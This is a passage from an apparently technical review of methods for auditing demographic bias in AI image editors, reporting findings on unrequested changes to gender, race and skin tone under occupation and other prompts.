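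Auditors need to run each edit with several seeds because one output may be unusual. Seo and colleagues used one seed for each editor and left seed tests to future work. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark of editing reliability, generates ten outputs for every task. An auditor who does the same can distinguish a portrait whose gender changes in one output from one whose gender changes in nine. StyleCLIP's global directions do not need several seeds, because they produce the same picture every time for the same code and settings.

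The hardest control is comparing editors at equal edit success, since stronger edits generally cause more changes of every kind. In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, the share of white women's photographs that changed gender under high-paid job prompts rose from 18% at strength 0.6 to 76% at strength 1.0. A difference in demographic change between two editors at their default settings may therefore reflect only how strongly they edit. The auditor can run each editor at several strengths and compare the results where edit success is the same.

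Rates of race change are easier to compare between models that complete a similar share of the requested edits. In Seo and colleagues' results, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Edit completed the edit in 92.0% and 93.9% of outputs, which is close enough for a reasonable comparison, and race appeared to change in 13.4% and 9.2%. Step1X-Edit had the lowest rate of race change, 8.0%, but it completed only 74.2% of the edits, so it may have preserved some faces by doing less to them.

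### Distance between classifier scores

Tanjim and colleagues measured demographic change with the FairFace classifier, which gives each face a score for every category of gender, race and age. For an attribute with *d* categories, they calculated:

distance = √[ Σ (*p*ᵢ(edited) − *p*ᵢ(original))² ]

Here *p*ᵢ is the score for category *i*, and the sum runs over all *d* categories. Suppose the male and female scores of a portrait move from (0.10, 0.90) to (0.40, 0.60). The differences are 0.30 and −0.30, their squares add up to 0.18, and the square root is 0.424.

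Tanjim and colleagues call this the root mean squared error (RMSE), but their printed formula doesn't divide the sum by the number of categories before taking the root, as an RMSE does. With that division, the result would be √(0.18 / 2), or 0.30. Omitting it doesn't affect a comparison of two methods on the same attribute, because both results are multiplied by the same factor, but it does affect how readers interpret a value and compare attributes. A complete change from one category to another gives 1.414 for both gender and race with the printed formula. With the division, it would give 1 for two genders and 0.535 for seven races.

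The distance also doesn't show the direction of the change. If the portrait moved from (0.40, 0.60) to (0.10, 0.90), looking more feminine, the distance would again be 0.424. An auditor who wants to know whether carpentry prompts make people look more masculine should also report the signed change in the male score, which is +0.30 in the earlier example and −0.30 in this one. The auditor should average this change separately for male and female source images, because a masculine shift in women and a feminine shift in men could otherwise cancel out.

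Very different changes can also produce the same average distance. For StyleCLIP's face edits, Tanjim and colleagues report an average gender distance of 0.3007. Under the printed formula, this could mean that every portrait's male score moved by about 0.21, or that about one portrait in five changed gender completely while the rest stayed the same. Reporting the share of portraits whose label changed would help to tell these cases apart, but it would miss smaller shifts. In the worked example, the classifier scores the woman's portrait as noticeably less feminine after the edit but still labels it "female".

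The scores are the classifier's confidence in its labels, and that confidence may depend on more than the face. A hard hat that hides long hair might raise the male score even if the face is unchanged. Before relying on the distance, an auditor could add the same hat to the portraits without any other edit and measure how far the scores move.

### Skin colour

Skin colour is a more direct measurement, since it needs no racial categories. The simplest method averages the brightness of the pixels in the face. But if an edit moves someone from a dim room to a bright office, the brightness rises even when the skin colour has not changed.

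The individual typology angle (ITA), a measure from dermatology, uses two values from a colour system called CIELAB. *L*\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and *b*\* runs from blue to yellow:

ITA = arctan[(*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*] × 180 / π

A higher individual typology angle (ITA) means lighter skin. With *L*\* = 70 and *b*\* = 15, the ITA is 53.1°. It falls to 45° if the skin darkens to *L*\* = 65, but also if warmer light raises *b*\* to 20 while *L*\* stays at 70, so ITA alone can't be used to determine whether the skin or the lighting changed.

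*Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* measured ITA on average faces. It blended the original portraits in each set into one face and the edited portraits into another, then compared the two. Blending reduces the influence of any one photograph, but it leaves a single number for 50 edits, so readers cannot tell whether everyone became slightly lighter or a few people became much lighter. Measuring the change in each portrait before averaging would distinguish these cases and allow a test of statistical significance.

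Balestri tried to remove the effects of lighting before measuring skin colour. The procedure evens out the contrast and uses the brightest background pixels to estimate the colour of the light. A mask selects the skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. An algorithm sorts the remaining pixels into four colour groups, and the largest groups determine the skin colour, which reduces the influence of glare and deep shadow.

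The generators often gave women blush, which still made their skin measure darker on the scales Balestri used. An occupation prompt that adds make-up could have the same effect on an edited portrait. The background correction could also fail if the edit replaces a white wall with a blue one, because the brightest background pixels would no longer show the colour of the light. It therefore makes sense to combine colour measurements with human ratings.

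### Face recognition and counts of unrequested edits

Face recognition gives a broader measure of whether someone still looks like the same person. Nair and colleagues compare the edited face with several other photographs of the same celebrity and keep the highest cosine similarity. They apply four edits in a row, calculate the percentage loss from the starting similarity after each one, and average the four losses. If the similarity starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.81, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.63, the losses are 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%, which average 20%.

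A loss of 20% could come from a different nose, lighter skin or a turned head, and the score does not show which. Most of the editors in this study had their largest losses on requests to change the pose. Face-recognition networks may also work better for some groups than for others. Nair and colleagues checked the unedited photographs and found no gender, age or skin-tone bias in the similarity scores. However, they had selected those photographs for their high scores, which left little room for a difference to appear. A check on unselected photographs would be more convincing.

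If the editing system uses an identity loss, the auditor should choose a different face-recognition network from the one in that loss. Otherwise, the system may do well mainly because it optimised the same score.

Nair and colleagues measured unintended change by counting unrequested edits, or overedits. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, to record eight features of each picture: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position. If the user asked for red hair and the next picture also had stubble, that counted as one overedit. Two overedits in a sequence of four edits give a rate of 0.5.

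The counts depend on which features are listed. The list leaves out skin tone, wrinkles and face shape, so an editor could lighten every face and the method would count no overedits. The method also could not record the toothbrush that Qwen-Edit sometimes added when asked for a "toothbrush mustache". Two of the eight features are facial hair, which gives men more features to lose or change. This may contribute to the finding that most editors overedit men more often.

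Labelling errors can also be counted as edits, for example when the model labels the same hair "straight" in one picture and "curly" in the next. Gemini matched the majority of four human annotators on 79.65% of labels, but on only 13 of the 65 pictures of people looking left.

### Why an editor that does nothing gets a perfect score

An editor that returns every photograph unchanged shows no bias on any of these measures. For every group, its classifier distance is 0, ITA does not change, face similarity does not fall and there are no overedits. A remedy can therefore appear to reduce bias by weakening the edit, unless the audit also reports edit success.

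Tanjim and colleagues measured edit success with an occupation classifier, whose score for the requested profession should rise after the edit. To interpret the score, readers need its value for the unedited portraits. A score of 0.16 represents a fairly successful edit if the unedited portraits score 0.02, but almost no edit if they score 0.15. The classifier may also have learned stereotypes from its training photographs. If it gives men higher scores for "carpenter", changing a woman into a man will count towards the edit's success.

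Combining edit success and preservation into one score can hide unintended changes. In the measure Nair and colleagues used, a model scores how well the edit was carried out and how well other changes were avoided, and the lower score becomes the result. In one example, the editor changed the hair colour when the user had asked only for a new hairstyle, and the combined score was still 0.8 out of 1. Reporting both scores for each output, along with the share of outputs that pass on both, would be more informative.

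### Why CLIP is a poor judge of CLIP-guided edits

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text description. A high score is weak evidence that a CLIP-guided edit worked, because the editor adjusted the image specifically to raise it.

This circularity also affects the measurement of bias. Suppose again that a goatee raises the CLIP score for "face of a carpenter" by 0.02. An audit that measures edit success with the CLIP score would then rate an edit higher for adding a goatee. A remedy that removed the goatee would lower the score by 0.02, so it would appear to make the edit worse.

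*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and other automatic scores on sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. When the images in each set were ranked by CLIP score, images of Black people generally came last. For occupations, the scores from the models tested were related to the share of workers in each job who are women, so an image tended to score higher if the person was of the gender more common in that job.

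They also used the scores as objectives, keeping the generator fixed and adjusting its starting noise to raise the score, much as StyleCLIP's latent optimisation adjusts a latent code. The prompts did not mention race or gender. When CLIP was the objective, a classifier relabelled more than 26% of the images of women as male after optimisation.

Some of this change might occur under any objective, because changing the noise changes the image. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore included, as a control, an objective that only increases fine detail and involves no training data. Subtracting the change seen with this control gives a better estimate of CLIP's contribution than the full 26%.

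Evaluations of debiasing methods still use CLIP in this way. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) uses CLIP both to guide the generator and to score how well the results match the prompt and the original output. It also measures similarity to the original output with DINOv2, a separate image model, which gives a more independent check on how much of the original is preserved, but not on whether the image matches the prompt.

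The wording of the evaluation prompt also affects CLIP scores. *DebFilter* (2026), which presents another method for balancing generated images, compared scores for neutral prompts and for prompts such as "A female sheriff". It reports that pictures of women matched the prompts with "female" better, while pictures of men tended to match the neutral ones better. Some of this is expected, since "female" correctly describes the women. But if an auditor uses the explicit prompt only for pictures of women, their scores rise because they show a woman, which can hide a weaker match to "sheriff".

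CLIP is sometimes also used to classify gender. *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* counted a change of gender when CLIP's label switched between "man" and "woman" after the edit. If CLIP associates a doctor's coat with men, adding the coat could switch the label even if the face stays the same. Testing CLIP on real photographs of female doctors would show how often this happens.

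Even without demographic bias, CLIP can be too crude to measure these changes. It matched human labels only 35.47% of the time on the eight features that Nair and colleagues tracked. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), an audit of cultural bias, applied a series of edits to the same pictures. Human quality ratings fell by an average of 44.2%, while the average CLIP score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale.

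CLIP does better on simpler questions about whole groups of images. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found that its CLIP-based measures of gender and race bias agreed in direction with human counts of the people shown. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) first tested CLIP on questions with known answers. With 50 photographs per group, CLIP associated beards with men, as expected, and showed no significant difference between Latino and white faces for the word "person". These results support using CLIP to look for large differences between groups after a similar check. They do not show that CLIP can assess a single edit or a system optimised for high CLIP scores.

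Scores based on human preferences are not a simple replacement. Two widely used ones, PickScore and HPS, are built from CLIP. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that both favour attractive faces, so an edit that beautifies someone when the user didn't request it could receive a higher quality score.

The better solution is to evaluate with models that were not used in the editing or training. Tanjim and colleagues did this with their gender, race, age and occupation classifiers. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) likewise used a vision-language model only for evaluation, not as a training reward. Separate models can still share biases, because many learned from similar web data.

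### Vision-language models and human raters as judges

Vision-language models are more flexible than CLIP because they can compare two portraits and answer specific questions about them. Seo and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini to rate each edit from 1 to 5. For edit success, 5 means the editor fully carried out the request. For race and gender, 1 means no change and 5 means a complete change. For skin tone, 3 means no change and higher values mean lighter skin.

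They also recruited 30 people to rate a sample of the outputs, with three people per image. These are the average scores for the same 500 edits:

| Editor | Edit success: models / humans | Skin tone: models / humans | Race change: models / humans | Gender change: models / humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 / 3.86 | 3.64 / 3.22 | 1.62 / 1.52 | 1.41 / 1.50 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 / 2.97 | 3.46 / 3.18 | 1.36 / 1.39 | 1.37 / 1.49 |
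| Qwen-Edit | 4.60 / 4.12 | 3.59 / 3.19 | 1.42 / 1.45 | 1.27 / 1.34 |

The models rated edit success higher than people did for all three editors, so an audit that relies on them may miss many failed edits. They also rated FLUX.2-dev slightly higher than Qwen-Edit, while people clearly preferred Qwen-Edit. Human and model scores for race and gender were much closer. For skin tone, the human averages exceeded the neutral value of 3 by only about a third as much as the models' averages did. Human ratings confirmed that lightening differed by race, but the models' scores appear to overstate the amount of lightening.

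The way Seo and colleagues combined the two models' scores may explain part of this. When the scores differed by one point, they averaged them and rounded up, so "no change" and "slightly lighter" became "slightly lighter", while "no change" and "slightly darker" became "no change". This rule inflates both the share of lightened portraits and edit success. Keeping the unrounded average would avoid the problem.

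The models also received the source person's race, gender and age as text. A judge told that a portrait shows a Latino man may compare the output with its learned associations with Latino men instead of with the photograph. An auditor could test for this by hiding the labels or giving false ones, and checking whether the scores change.

Model judges can also be stricter than people. In *HYPE-EDIT-1*, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority of five human raters in roughly 80% of cases, but it often failed edits for subtle changes that the raters accepted. Because the leniency of model judges varies, an auditor cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

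Agreement rates are also easier to interpret alongside human agreement and the agreement expected by chance. *VETO* (2026), a project on protecting photographs from unwanted AI editing, had five people judge whether 300 edits succeeded. Any two of them agreed 82.1% of the time on average. The vision-language model Gemini agreed with the human majority on 87.0% of the edits, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. These two figures imply that about 68% agreement would have occurred by chance, because most edits had the same outcome. Qwen, another vision-language model, reached 71.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.37. When it answered four separate questions instead of one combined prompt, its agreement fell to 56.5%.

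How well a model judge agrees with human raters also depends on the question it is given. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) reports a rank correlation between the best model judge and human raters of 0.84 for whether an edit followed the instruction, but only 0.41 for visual plausibility. A judge that reliably recognises a carpenter's apron may therefore be much less reliable on a slight change in skin tone, so each question needs its own comparison with human ratings.

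A model judge can agree well with people and still be unstable. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested five model judges by changing details that should not affect the verdict. All five gave higher ratings when the prompt falsely claimed that most people liked the edit. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture changed the ratings more than adjusting the brightness or colour of the whole image. When the judges chose between two edits, swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of one model's decisions, while repeating the question without a swap reversed only 10.5%.

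Huang and colleagues also measured how much the ratings varied when nothing had changed. On a ten-point scale, Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings moved by roughly 1.5 to 1.8 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for Kimi K2.5. A one-point shift in Gemini's rating of a single portrait is therefore weak evidence of a real change. Averages over many portraits are more reliable if the errors do not differ by group.

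Human raters are the best available check on perceived change, but they also have limits. Of Seo and colleagues' 30 raters, 17 were White, eight were Black and one was Asian, while the portraits were split evenly across seven racial categories. With three ratings per image, a one-point change in one person's rating moves the average by a third of a point.

An auditor can test both kinds of judge for demographic bias by showing them an unedited portrait twice, once as the source and once as its supposed edit. The correct scores are 1 for race and gender change and 3 for skin tone. If a judge reports lightening more often for identical pairs showing Black people than for those showing White people, the auditor should attribute the difference to the judge rather than the editor.

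## What occupation and identity prompts change in practice

Audits of both older and current image editors have found unrequested changes in apparent gender, race, skin tone and age. The reported rates vary widely, partly because the audits measure different things. Few included the neutral prompt needed to separate the effect of naming an occupation from the effect of editing in general.

### Early reports on CLIP-guided generators

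A single remark in a supplement is the only evidence that StyleGAN-NADA produces mostly men for "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse". Gal and colleagues attribute the pattern to the web data CLIP learned from, but they give no counts, so "mostly" could mean 60% or 95%, and readers can't compare the share of men before and after retraining. An auditor could easily get counts by generating 1,000 pairs of faces with the frozen and the retrained generator and recording how many women became men and how many men became women.

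In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured the effect of a prompt about national identity on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people pictured were volunteers from the United States who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White. VQGAN-CLIP started from each portrait and adjusted it for 200 steps towards the text "an American person". The researchers chose a version of VQGAN trained on artwork because versions that draw more photographic faces often left out the eyes or nose. To track skin tone, they averaged the brightness of a 50 × 50 pixel square on the forehead.

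For Black volunteers, average skin brightness rose 35% over the first 80 steps, from 134.84 to 181.89. The largest increases for the other groups were 20.4% for Latino, 15.7% for White and 13% for Asian volunteers. After step 80, the system began to add American flags and bald eagles. After step 100, a flag or long blond hair often covered the forehead, so the later measurements are no longer of skin.

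Wolfe and Caliskan report no run with a neutral prompt such as "a person". This matters because White faces also became lighter, so some of the change may come from the artwork generator or from optimising a portrait with CLIP, whatever the prompt. Subtracting the 15.7% increase for White faces from the 35% increase for Black faces leaves about 19 percentage points, but this is only a rough correction because the same rise of 20 units is 15% for a face that starts at 134.84 and 10% for one that starts at 200.

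The differences between groups also don't simply follow CLIP's associations. Wolfe and Caliskan tested how closely CLIP matches portraits to "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America". Asian portraits matched the phrase much better than White portraits, with an effect size of 1.19, while the difference between Black and White portraits was only 0.22 (they treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large). If this association determined how much faces were lightened, Asian faces should have changed more than Black faces, but they changed much less. The results fit better with a pull towards one light complexion, which would move the darkest faces furthest. The word "American" may set that complexion, but testing this would require a comparison with "a person".

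Wolfe and Caliskan also tried the prompt without a starting portrait. The system tended to draw flags, eagles and the word "American". When a person appeared, they were White and usually blond, but the pictures were too inconsistent for the researchers to draw a quantitative conclusion.

### Fourteen occupations in three editing systems

Tanjim and colleagues tested 14 occupations, including nurse, cleaner, plumber, truck driver, farmer and software developer. They edited 40 pictures for each occupation with each of three systems, which makes 560 edits per system. Two of the systems were versions of StyleCLIP, one with a generator of faces and the other with a generator of upper-body pictures, which had learned from stock photographs of people at work. The third was InstructPix2Pix. These are the average results before any attempt to reduce bias:

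| System | Gender change | Race change | Age change | Occupation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, faces | 0.3007 | 0.1092 | 0.1382 | 0.2033 |
| StyleCLIP, upper body | 0.2663 | 0.1646 | 0.1394 | 0.2228 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.3505 | 0.1942 | 0.1252 | 0.3463 |

The first three columns give the distance between a classifier's scores before and after the edit, so 0 means no change. The last column gives a second classifier's score for the requested occupation, where higher is better.

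If every change were a complete switch from one category to another, the gender distances would mean that about 21% of the portraits changed gender with the face version of StyleCLIP, 19% with the upper-body version and 25% with InstructPix2Pix. For race, the shares would be 8%, 12% and 14%. The real outputs probably include many partial changes, so these percentages only illustrate the size of the distances.

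These distances don't measure the direction of the changes, and Tanjim and colleagues give only selected examples of it. The prompts "carpenter" and "plumber" added moustaches to women, "writer" made a young person look older, and "software engineer" lightened a person's skin. These examples show that such changes occur, but not how often.

Tanjim and colleagues drew on earlier research that had identified the occupations with the strongest gender and racial bias, so an average over all occupations might well be lower. They also report no results for a neutral prompt, so some of the 0.3007 might appear even with "face of a person". Inversion errors are a less likely explanation for the StyleCLIP results, because the generators themselves produced the source pictures, so the pictures' latent codes were already available.

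InstructPix2Pix had the largest changes in gender and race, but it also had by far the highest occupation score. It is easiest to compare with the upper-body version of StyleCLIP, because the source pictures for both came from the same generator. InstructPix2Pix's gender distance was 32% higher than StyleCLIP's, its race distance 18% higher and its occupation score 55% higher. It may therefore have changed gender and race more just because it edited more strongly.

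### Whether visible clothing protects the face

Compared with the face version of StyleCLIP, the upper-body version's demographic distance was 11% lower for gender, 51% higher for race and almost the same for age. Only the gender result supports the idea that visible clothing reduces demographic change by giving the system another way to show an occupation.

The two tests differed in several ways besides clothing, so neither difference can safely be attributed to clothing alone. The face version used prompts such as "Face of a carpenter", while the upper-body version used prompts such as "A plumber person". The source pictures also showed different people. A face takes up less of an upper-body picture, which gives the classifier fewer pixels to work from, so its scores for seven racial categories may vary more even when the face has hardly changed. The published averages have no margins of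 error, so the gender difference could also be due to chance.

The upper-body edits may also have been harder. In one of Tanjim and colleagues' examples, the source picture showed a nurse in uniform with medical equipment, and the prompt was for a plumber. StyleCLIP had to remove the signs of one occupation and add those of another, and it failed to preserve the person's identity.

The stock photographs used to train the generator may also explain the higher race distance. If most of the farmers in them were White, the generator could have learned to link farm clothing with light skin. Changing a person's clothes to farm clothing would then also lighten their skin, so the generator's ability to draw clothing would increase the race distance.

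A better experiment would run the same generator, source pictures and prompts twice. StyleCLIP could change every style channel in the first run, and the auditor would lock the channels that control clothing in the second. If faces changed more with the clothing locked, visible clothing would indeed protect them from change. The auditor would have to compare the runs at equal edit success, since locking the clothing would probably weaken the edit.

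### High-paid and low-paid occupations in Stable Diffusion

*Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses CLIP text conditioning. To edit a picture, the model adds noise to it and then removes the noise while following the text prompt. The "strength" setting controls how much noise it adds, with a default of 0.8 and a maximum of 1.0.

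The study used 25 faces from each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. It did this once with photographs from the Chicago Face Database and once with synthetic portraits. The high-paid prompts asked for a doctor and a CEO, and the low-paid prompts for a dishwasher and a fast-food worker. The table shows the share of edits that changed CLIP's gender label, averaged over Black and White faces:

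| Source | Occupations | Strength 0.6 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, photographs | high-paid | 19% | 45% | 74% |
| Men, photographs | high-paid | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| Women, synthetic | high-paid | 3% | 30% | 81% |
| Men, synthetic | high-paid | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Women, photographs | low-paid | 2% | 12% | 29% |
| Men, photographs | low-paid | 30% | 52% | 57% |
| Women, synthetic | low-paid | 6% | 29% | 49% |
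| Men, synthetic | low-paid | 12% | 26% | 40% |

The most striking result, that gender changed for 81% of women and 4% of men at maximum strength, is weak evidence about editing because hardly any information about the source person's gender survives at that strength. Adding the two rates in the table is a way to check this. If the system ignored the source and drew a man 80% of the time, it would change the gender of 80% of the women and 20% of the men, and the rates would add up to 100%. The more the source influences the output, the further the sum falls below 100%.

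At maximum strength, the female-to-male and male-to-female rates for high-paid occupations add up to 85% for synthetic portraits and 82% for photographs. For low-paid occupations, they add up to 89% and 86%. Subtracting these sums from 100% shows that starting with a man instead of a woman raised the chance of a male output by only 11 to 18 percentage points. The 81% therefore mainly reflects whom Stable Diffusion draws when asked for a doctor or a CEO, and the source portrait has little influence.

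The default strength is a better test of editing. At that setting, prompts for high-paid occupations led the system to change the gender of 45% of the women and 12% of the men in photographs, and 30% of the women and 1% of the men in synthetic portraits. The rates for women and men sum to 57% for photographs and 31% for synthetic portraits, so the source image still has a substantial influence.

At strength 0.6, prompts for high-paid occupations changed the gender of women and men in photographs at almost equal rates, 19% and 15%. Low-paid prompts changed the gender of only 2% of the women but 30% of the men, which suggests that occupation had an effect. The study had no neutral prompt, but the two kinds of occupation serve as a partial control for each other. If Stable Diffusion were simply worse at preserving women's gender, the women's rate would have been high for both.

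The edits also changed skin tone. In photographs edited at maximum strength, high-paid prompts raised the ITA (higher values mean lighter skin) of the average Black woman's face by 37.39° and that of the average Black man's by 35.56°. The average White faces became 1.40° to 1.65° darker.

Much of this lightening also occurs because the edits don't preserve the source image. Before editing, the average White man had an ITA of 41.91° and the average Black man −17.73°, a gap of about 60°. After the edits for high-paid occupations, the gap was about 23°. Stable Diffusion moved both groups towards a similar light complexion, and White faces were already close to it.

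Occupation also had an effect. At maximum strength, the average face from Black men's photographs was about 15° lighter with high-paid prompts than with low-paid ones, and the difference for White men's photographs was about 8°. At the default strength, the difference for Black men was only 3°, which may be due to chance.

### Portrait edits with editors from 2025 and 2026

Newer editors preserve much more of the source picture, but in 2026 Seo and colleagues still found widespread skin lightening. Half of the prompts behind their 5,040 edits concerned occupations, such as senior executive, politician, housekeeper and athlete. The other half concerned situations such as using a wheelchair, ageing or receiving free meals.

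Two vision-language models judged that between 62% and 71% of the outputs had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White portraits. Human raters also found differences by race but saw much less lightening on average, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the overall level of lightening.

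Race appeared to change much more often in portraits of people who were not White. Each cell in this table represents about 240 edits:

| Race in source portrait | Qwen-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
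| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

White portraits had the lowest rate with all three editors, but the order of the other groups varied. For example, Qwen-Edit changed Southeast Asian portraits most often, while Step1X-Edit rarely changed them. These differences may depend on the individual photographs, because the 240 edits in each cell come from only 12 people.

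Some of the recorded changes could also come from the judges, who knew each source portrait's race label. If a portrait labelled Latino or Middle Eastern already looked White to a judge, the judge might report a change that the editor had not made. This explanation is less plausible for portraits labelled Black, which are harder to mistake for portraits of White people.

In one example, an image editor asked to show a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed the texture of her hair. In another, an Indian man in his fifties was given lighter skin and a narrower nose when he was edited to be a surgeon. By contrast, an editor asked to show a White man in his sixties as a housekeeper left his professional clothes unchanged.

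It is unclear how much of the lightening comes from the occupations. Seo and colleagues report the pattern for prompts with and without an occupation, which suggests that the editors tend to lighten skin in general. They did not include a neutral prompt to measure this tendency by itself. The judges may also have mistaken brighter lighting for lighter skin.

In a separate test of gender stereotypes, 84% of FLUX.2-dev's outputs and 86% of Qwen-Edit's matched the stereotype for the occupation. These figures don't measure how often a person's gender changed, because each request included both a man and a woman. In one sentence, for example, a chief thanks a nurse because "she" gave excellent care. An editor that draws the woman as the nurse and the man as the chief matches the stereotype without changing anyone's gender.

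The main test gives a better idea of how often gender changed. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change), the average scores were 1.41 for FLUX.2-dev, 1.28 for Step1X-Edit and 1.20 for Qwen-Edit. Since no output could score below 1, gender changed completely in at most about 10% of FLUX.2-dev's outputs, 7% of Step1X-Edit's and 5% of Qwen-Edit's. Partial changes could be more common. Even so, gender changes were probably much rarer than in the Stable Diffusion study at its default strength, although the prompts and measurements were too different for an exact comparison.

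### Hair, accessory and pose edits

Nair and colleagues tested how image editors treat different groups when the prompt does not mention an occupation. They asked for changes to hair, accessories and head position in 1,066 celebrity photographs. Each photograph went through 35 sequences of four edits, and the six editors produced about a million images in total.

The editors carried out most requests about equally well for women and men and for people with light and dark skin. Nair and colleagues considered a gap prominent if it exceeded 3 points on a 100-point scale. In the first of their two photograph collections, only FLUX.1-dev had a gender gap that large. In the second, which also has labels for skin tone, a few other gaps exceeded 3 points, including one of 4.4 points between light and dark skin when Nano Banana added accessories.

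Some editors preserved the person's likeness less evenly across groups. In the second collection, Qwen-Edit lost more of the likeness for women than for men in all four types of test, with gaps of 6.4 to 7.7 percentage points. FLUX.1-dev lost more for people with dark skin, but it is a poor guide to how a good editor behaves because it lost over 80% of the face similarity on average, often by producing cartoonish pictures. Most editors also preserved older faces less well in the second collection.

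The clearest differences were in unrequested edits. In the first collection, men had more of these in 19 of the 20 combinations of editor and test. In the second, dark-skinned men had the most in 23 of 24. The table shows the number of unrequested edits per 100 instructions when the sequences mixed hair, accessories and pose:

| Editor | Dark-skinned men | Next most affected group |
|---|---|---|
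| Nano Banana | 39.0 | Light-skinned men, 21.5 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext-Pro | 41.4 | Light-skinned men, 24.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 42.8 | Light-skinned men, 29.1 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 46.4 | Dark-skinned women, 35.0 |
| Qwen-Edit | 52.1 | Light-skinned men, 31.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 101.3 | Light-skinned men, 81.1 |

The method's attention to facial hair may explain part of the difference between men and women, but it can't easily explain the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned men, because the same features apply to both.

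Hair texture may explain part of this difference. Bagel-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext-Pro and Qwen-Edit often straightened people's hair when asked for a bob cut. The method counts straightening as an unrequested edit, which can't happen to someone whose hair is already straight. If more of the dark-skinned men had curly hair, they would have more unrequested edits. Straightening could also affect how viewers perceive a person's ethnicity, even if the skin tone stays the same.

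The second collection's 95 photographs of dark-skinned men show only 16 individuals, which is another reason for caution. All the editors also treated younger and older faces differently. In most cases older faces had more unrequested edits, but the second collection includes very few older people.

The study's count of unrequested edits leaves out skin tone, so it does not contradict Seo and colleagues' findings on skin tone. The study also did not test requests for occupations, so it does not show that current editors are free of occupational stereotypes. Nair and colleagues did check whether editors performed better on men when the requested edit was stereotypically male, such as a handlebar moustache, and found no such bias.

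### Whether CLIP is the cause

There is good evidence that CLIP associates some occupations with gender. Tanjim and colleagues collected about 1,000 stock photographs for each occupation and used CLIP scores to rank them against photographs of other occupations. CLIP did poorly on administrative assistants, which could mean that the job is hard to recognise. But for plumbers and farmers, it misranked photographs of women more often than photographs of men.

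This does not prove that the associations cause the changes in edited pictures. Experiments that change one part of a system provide better evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised images for the CLIP score, which caused a classifier to label many of the women as male. Tanjim and colleagues removed the estimated gender component from CLIP's text embedding, which reduced the average gender change in all three systems but also weakened the edits. Together, these experiments support the conclusion that CLIP contributes to the problem in systems that depend on it.

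Current editors show that similar changes can occur without CLIP's text encoder. Seo and colleagues report that none of the three editors they tested uses it. They list T5, a language model, as the text encoder for FLUX.2-dev, and versions of Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, for Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Edit. These descriptions are worth checking against each developer's documentation, since audits can misdescribe models. Nair and colleagues' results are less useful here because some of the editors they tested, such as Nano Banana, are commercial services whose components outsiders cannot inspect.

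If the descriptions are right, an editor can lighten skin or change apparent race without CLIP's text encoder. CLIP could still cause bias in the older systems. For example, it could be why StyleCLIP adds a goatee, even if Qwen-Edit lightens skin because of its own training data. Seo and colleagues don't name a cause because they didn't vary the training data, the architecture or the way the editors generate images.

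An editor without CLIP's text encoder may also have inherited some of CLIP's associations through its training data. Developers have used CLIP scores to select training images, including those in the public dataset LAION-400M. If CLIP gives lower scores to pictures of female plumbers than to pictures of male plumbers, this filtering could remove a larger share of the pictures of women. Any model trained on the remaining pictures would then learn from a more stereotyped sample.

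Wolfe and Caliskan's comparison of CLIP with two similar models, SLIP and BLIP, suggests that the associations are not unique to CLIP. All three matched words such as "we" and "our" better with portraits of White people than with portraits of Asian people, with effect sizes of 0.46 for CLIP, 0.64 for SLIP and 0.51 for BLIP. SLIP is the more informative comparison because it was trained on 15 million pictures and captions from Flickr, whereas most of BLIP's training data came from LAION-400M. The results for Latino portraits differed between models. They matched these words less well than White portraits did in CLIP, but better in SLIP.

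SLIP would also allow a more direct test, since it has the same architecture as CLIP. An auditor could repeat the "American person" experiment with SLIP in place of CLIP, keeping the generator, portraits and number of steps the same, and run "a person" as a control with both. If only CLIP lightened faces more for "an American person" than for "a person", the cause would be how CLIP was trained. If both did, the association would probably be common in web captions, and replacing CLIP with another model trained on such captions would not remove it. The test is much harder for editors such as InstructPix2Pix, whose image network was trained with one text encoder and would need retraining for each replacement.

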